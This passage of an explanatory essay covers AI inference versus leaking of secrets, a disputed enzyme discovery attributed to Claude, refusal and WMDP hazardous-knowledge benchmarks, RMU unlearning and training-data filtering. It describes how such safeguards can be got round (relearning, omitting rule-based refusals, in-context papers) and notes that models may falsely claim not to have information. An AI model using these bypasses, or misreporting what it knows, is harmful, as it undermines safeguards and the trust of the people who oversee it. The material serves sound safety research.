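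Secrecy can be almost the only defence for an unrepaired software flaw. CryptoLib had another, because an attacker also needed access to the machine. But secrecy lasts only until someone else searches the same code and finds the flaw, and AI has made searching easy. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos become widely available, developers will have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. If the maintainer finds the flaw first, the same deduction protects users, which fits the 2021 report's remark that inferring a secret is not always harmful.

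### The disputed enzyme discovery

A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to tell inference from leaking. On 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, Anthropic announced that Claude had made a discovery in DNA data with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the search in the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Claude agents surveyed reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion groups of proteins. A family from jumbo phages, large viruses that infect bacteria, was among the most promising. The enzyme's gene was next to a series of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd series of repeats.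 The new system's function is unknown.

In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) gives the fullest account of both sides. Mestre's team had studied the enzymes for four years and known of the repeats for more than one year, but had published none of this work. The team used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team typed. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its molecular biology team could not read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing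 the system.

The match between the two findings doesn't show whether Claude leaked the result or inferred it, because two teams that read the same DNA correctly should see the same repeats. If Claude had repeated an error from the Copenhagen drafts or used the team's private nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", that would have been strong evidence of a leak. Mapmakers have caught plagiarists in a similar way, by adding streets that don't exist.

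An independent auditor could search the training data for the team's phrases, though a paraphrase might escape the search. The auditor could also ask Claude about repeats in jumbo phages without showing it any DNA. A good answer would suggest memory, provided that Claude did worse on comparable unpublished findings that nobody had typed into it. The auditor could also scramble the repeats in the DNA data and have Claude search it again. If Claude still reported the repeats, it could not have got them from the DNA.

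Yoon and colleagues offer evidence of this last kind. They write that the session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats as it examined the DNA, and they trace this to internal signals in the model Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude could see the repeats for itself, but it comes from one party to the dispute, and Claude may still have half-remembered a hint that made this family seem worth a closer look. How much people guided Claude is a separate question, which the full prompts would help settle. As Bot Mutiny points out, the technical report describes the search as free of human intervention but the later analysis as directed by its authors, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited the find "mostly, though not entirely," to Claude.

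On the public evidence, deduction from the DNA seems more likely than a leak from the Copenhagen chats. The enzyme was already known, and other people had seen the pattern. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us know about these systems". If many biologists knew about the finding, the model could also have learned of it from hints in papers or talks on the web.

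The route makes little difference to the Copenhagen team's loss, because someone else announced the pattern first. The size of the loss is less certain. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which one biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is what the system does. The Copenhagen team can still investigate that question, and Mestre has stopped using Claude.

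## Measuring and removing hazardous knowledge

### A test of refusals

*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) turned the 2021 report's categories, including its entry on sensitive information, into a test. The researchers collected 939 questions that they thought a responsible model should not simply answer. They placed 136 of these under "Risks from leaking or inferring sensitive information", by which they meant information about organisations and governments. The 2021 heading had "correctly" before "inferring". Leaving it out suits the test, because the researchers did not check whether the models' answers were true.

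GPT-4 drafted the questions, leaving gaps for names in some of them, and the researchers filled the gaps with organisations that had sponsored AI conferences. One question, similar to the 2021 report's question about NASA, is whether Alibaba uses outdated software with security risks, which the researchers could include without knowing the answer.

Three people sorted six models' answers to 939 questions into six categories. Five of these are generally harmless: declining, disputing the question's premise, giving both sides, answering with a disclaimer, and not knowing or having no access to the information. The sixth, doing as the user asks, generally counts as harmful. Llama 2 gave three harmful answers, none concerning sensitive information. ChatGPT gave 14, Claude 16, GPT-4 23, Vicuna 52 and ChatGLM2 85. When a question was about an organisation or a person, the models mostly refused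 or said they could not access the information.

These results don't show whether any model held a secret. Suppose one model has memorised a list of Alibaba's software and declines to discuss it, while another has never seen such a list and makes one up. The first model passes and the second fails, although only the first could leak anything. A reply such as "I don't have access to that" doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, since a model can learn the phrase as a polite way to decline. To find out what a model has memorised, a tester has to know the true answer, as Carlini and colleagues did when they planted secrets in training data. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that refused every request would get the best score.

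### Questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests what language models know. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The whole project cost more than $200,000.

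A public exam on how to build weapons would itself be an information hazard. The team therefore asked about knowledge close to the danger: an earlier step, a neighbouring topic or one component of a larger whole. In biology, that meant expert-level virology, which lies between textbook facts about cells and instructions for making a weapon. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set under US export rules.

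The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. One small model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove its hazardous knowledge. This supports using the public questions as a substitute for the private ones, although results from a single model are weak evidence.

Li and colleagues cite neither Bostrom nor the 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues. To explain why they published no hazardous questions, they cite two biosecurity papers, from 2018 and 2019, with "information hazards" in their titles. Bostrom's idea may have reached WMDP through biosecurity research, but the citations give no evidence that the 2021 report influenced it.

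A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the background facts probably can't help much with a weapon. A high score suggests that the model can recall those facts, but it may still be unable to turn them into a working plan.

Later work has shown that part of the score comes from skill at taking tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% on the biology questions. When they showed three models the options without the questions, the models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three got the same 405 questions right, almost a third of the total. The researchers dropped these and kept the other 868 as a harder version. This may remove too many questions, because a model that knows virology can sometimes pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question.

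### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Li and colleagues published a method for this along with WMDP, called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It acts on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token. A model computes them in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. RMU disrupts an early layer, but only for hazardous text:

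1. Make two copies of the model. One stays frozen for comparison, and the training program changes the other.
2. Choose a random direction u, which is a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and keep it for the whole procedure.
3. Run hazardous text through the changing copy. At the chosen layer, measure how far its activations are from c·u, a point some distance along the random direction.
4. Run ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia, through both copies and measure how far apart their activations are.
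5. Adjust the changing copy to reduce a weighted sum of the two measurements, then repeat from step 3 with new text.

In symbols, with M(t) for the changing copy's activations at token t and M₀(t) for the frozen copy's:

forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

The number c sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become, and α sets how much weight ordinary text receives. For Zephyr-7B, the researchers used c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. If the forget loss fell to zero, every hazardous token would produce the same activations at that layer, and the later layers could not distinguish one question from another. In practice, the size of the activations seems to matter more than their direction. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a deliberately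 chosen direction, until the researchers found that the benefit came from making them large.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's other abilities. The table gives accuracy before and after RMU, with general knowledge measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

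| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The averages for general knowledge don't show the serious losses in related subjects, which would affect ordinary users such as a nursing student with a question about viruses. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52% to 26%, which is about chance, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%.

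The biology scores may also be too low to be explained by ignorance alone. Someone who knew no virology but always picked the longest option would get 46%, well above the 31% to 34% that these models scored. A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained without most of the relevant text still got 40% on the full set. RMU probably prevents a model from making sense of such questions at all, including clues that would help it guess. In two trial attacks on Yi-34B, the unlearned version produced gibberish. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

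Researchers have often recovered knowledge that unlearning appeared to have removed. Li and colleagues designed their unlearning method, RMU, for models that stay on a provider's servers, and warned that it does not make a model safe to release for anyone to download and modify. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

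Some newer methods leave hazardous knowledge in the model. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, argue that methods that change a model's parameters often suppress behaviour without removing the knowledge. Their system keeps the parameters unchanged and uses a language model to write refusal rules in plain English from examples of the unwanted material. It then checks each new question against the relevant rules. With the model Qwen3-14B, it refused 94% to 96% of WMDP questions in the three subjects, and only 3% of general-knowledge questions.

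Pan and Wang call their rule-based method unlearning, but they measured refusals, much as Wang and colleagues had done in 2023. The model still contains all the knowledge it had before. This may be good enough for a company that runs the model itself and can apply the rules to every question, but anyone with a downloaded copy can leave the rules out.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes chosen material before training, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the biology papers collected for WMDP. Their strong filter dropped every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. A weaker filter used the same rule for most of the training, but in the final stage a small classifier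 decided which of the flagged documents to drop. Even when the classifier checked flagged documents in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computing required.

On a labelled test set, the term list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

On the harder version of the WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, and the filtered models scored 35% (strong) and 34% (weak). When the model had to rate each answer separately, without comparing the options, the strong filter lowered the score from 36% to 24%, which is no better than chance. Filtering left general knowledge almost unchanged. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because the filter's terms came from a collection that includes the papers behind the test questions. The unfiltered model also had little knowledge to begin with, because the team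 trained it only until it passed 50% on the original questions.

Filtering performed best when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the hazardous knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers concede that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms, but they expect that good text on truly dangerous subjects would be harder to obtain than the computing power needed for the training.

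They also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This had no clear benefit, and some of the false documents even raised the models' scores.

Deleting whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, and it can miss a dangerous sentence in a document about something else. Models can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2 learned some French from quotations scattered across English web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and a small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, these tokens stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. The second version loses some context, but it leaves less information for a model that can piece facts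 together in the way *Connecting the Dots* demonstrated.

When medical tokens were replaced in its training data, Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is encouraging for larger models, but Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train one capable enough to test on real dangers.

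Two other projects try to address what filters miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in a known part of its parameters, which the developer then erases. In a test on Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject, this removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data and also adjusted the model at intervals during training to make such text less probable. To bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, someone would need more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

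All of these studies used small models and a substitute subject. Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories do some filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and its costs and errors make it hard to apply to very large datasets.

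Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on scientific paper abstracts and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the context. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding a safeguard somewhat like RMU made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood the team's strongest attack.

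O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find such papers without a model's help. They also see a use for this weakness, because a provider could keep hazardous material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

### Company secrets and classified facts

WMDP, RMU and the filters deal with published technical subjects. They are much harder to apply to one company's secret or a classified fact.

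Unlearning and filtering both start from examples, which is an obstacle when the information is secret. A developer can collect the relevant virology papers because they are public. But to have a manufacturing process removed, its owner would have to describe it to the AI developer, and the resulting list of search terms would show anyone who saw it what the company wanted to hide. A long, random password is easier to handle because the owner can supply a hash of it, which the developer can compare with hashes of the strings in the training data without seeing the password.

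RMU can also remove harmless knowledge related to its target. Zephyr-7B lost most of its knowledge of virology along with the hazardous part, and using RMU to remove one battery recipe might similarly damage the model's knowledge of batteries.

Testing for an individual secret is also difficult, because the tester has to ask for the secret itself. WMDP can use substitute questions because knowledge of a technical field tends to come as a whole, so a model that does badly on the public questions will probably do badly on the dangerous ones. But a model's general knowledge of a field doesn't show whether it knows a particular secret. It may know all the published chemistry of batteries and nothing about one firm's recipe, or it may have memorised the recipe from a stray document and know little else.

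This could follow the example of the 122 private questions. People already entitled to know the secret would write the questions, keep them private and publish only the score. They would need to run the model on their own computers, because a question sent to the developer could reveal what they are worried about. Multiple choice would be a poor format, since a model with no knowledge would get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. An open question with a precise answer, such as a temperature or the name of a supplier, is much harder to guess.

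If a model revealed a classified fact, the testers might not be allowed to tell the developer which one. In that case, they could only ask the developer to remove knowledge of a wider subject, such as nuclear weapon design. The developer could not check whether the fact was gone, so the testers would have to rerun their questions on every new version of the model.
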